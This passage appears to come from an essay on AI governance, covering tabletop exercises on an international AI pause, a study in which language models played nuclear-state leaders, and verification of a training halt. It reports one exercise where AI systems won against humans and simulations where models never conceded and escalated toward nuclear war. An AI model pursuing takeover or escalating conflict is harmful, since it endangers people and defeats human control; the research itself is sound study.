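Two other tabletop exercises reversed the roles of the superpowers. In one, a competent American government that greatly feared AI led an international pause, and the human players won easily. China accepted the pause because it would probably have lost the race otherwise. In the other, China feared AI and wanted a pause, but the United States was ahead and didn't share its fear. China had nothing to offer that the Americans wanted, and couldn't even get economic partners such as Brazil to back its proposal. The AI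 systems won. This is the problem described earlier, in which the leading state sees no reason to stop. But the second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, and one of its organisers thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early on.

Such exercises can expose options and misunderstandings that a formal model leaves out. They can't measure how much risk a real president would run, because the players face no real danger and the designers have already decided how dangerous the AI is. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the think tank CNAS recommends an exercise on when the United States might intervene to stop China from building AGI. If officials played it, they might learn where they disagree. Beijing would learn little unless they published the results, and even then it could suspect that they had staged the exercise.

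### Language models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the human players with three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear-armed state in a series of crises. On every turn, each side publicly signalled what it would do and chose its actual move without seeing the other side's. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had chosen the move knew of the change.

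Across 21 matches and 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, not even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. After a nuclear signal or strike, the opponent reduced its aggression only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint worked against it in matches without a deadline. It usually signalled restraint and acted accordingly, and its rivals escalated because they believed it. It lost all of these matches. A government that proves it is eager to halt faces a similar problem when it then has to bargain over terms. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won 75% of its matches. A fixed end date for a halt might likewise encourage a late sprint, though Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of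 the deadline from that of the scenario.

Human leaders do make concessions, unlike the models in these simulations, so the results are a poor forecast of what governments will do. In 1962, Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey. In Sechser's data, 41% of targets gave in completely. Payne also cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' refusal to concede may come from their training or from the way the game defines winning. The concessions on offer were also one-sided, whereas a joint halt requires both sides to give something up. The findings would matter more directly if officials started relying on such models for advice in a crisis.

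### How training runs differ from weapons tests

A large nuclear explosion is a distinct event that other countries can detect from thousands of miles away. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, it was therefore obvious at once, and the United States could respond within weeks. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may not be a distinct event or an observable one.

A nuclear test also only checks a design. By 1958, all three countries in the moratorium had working weapons, and a state that tested in secret would still have had to build the new ones. A training run produces the AI system itself, which its owner can copy and use straight away. The 1961 tests also did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, because the United States could still retaliate. States might be much more tempted to break a halt to frontier training than they were to break the test moratorium.

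Kennedy's laboratories became less ready to test as the moratorium went on, but during an AI halt, readiness to resume may grow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan under which the United States and China would pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. Even if both comply, computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme could reach the frontier in less time each year. Suppose a hidden run would take two years on the chips a state could conceal at the start of the halt, and the number it could conceal doubles annually. A run begun two years into the halt would then take only six months. If detecting the run and responding took nine months, the response would come too late, although it would have been in time against a run begun at the start.

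New training methods could shorten the time further, and limits on chips don't cover them. The 1963 treaty had a comparable gap, underground testing, but its negotiators knew about it and chose to leave it open.

Some of the differences favour AI inspectors. A small underground nuclear test needs little more than a bomb and a shaft or tunnel, whereas a frontier run currently occupies thousands of specialised chips for months and uses a lot of power. Preparations for the 1961 tests stayed hidden for about seven weeks. A cheat would probably have to hide a frontier run for much longer, and hiding it for even seven weeks would be harder if inspectors already knew where most of the chips were.
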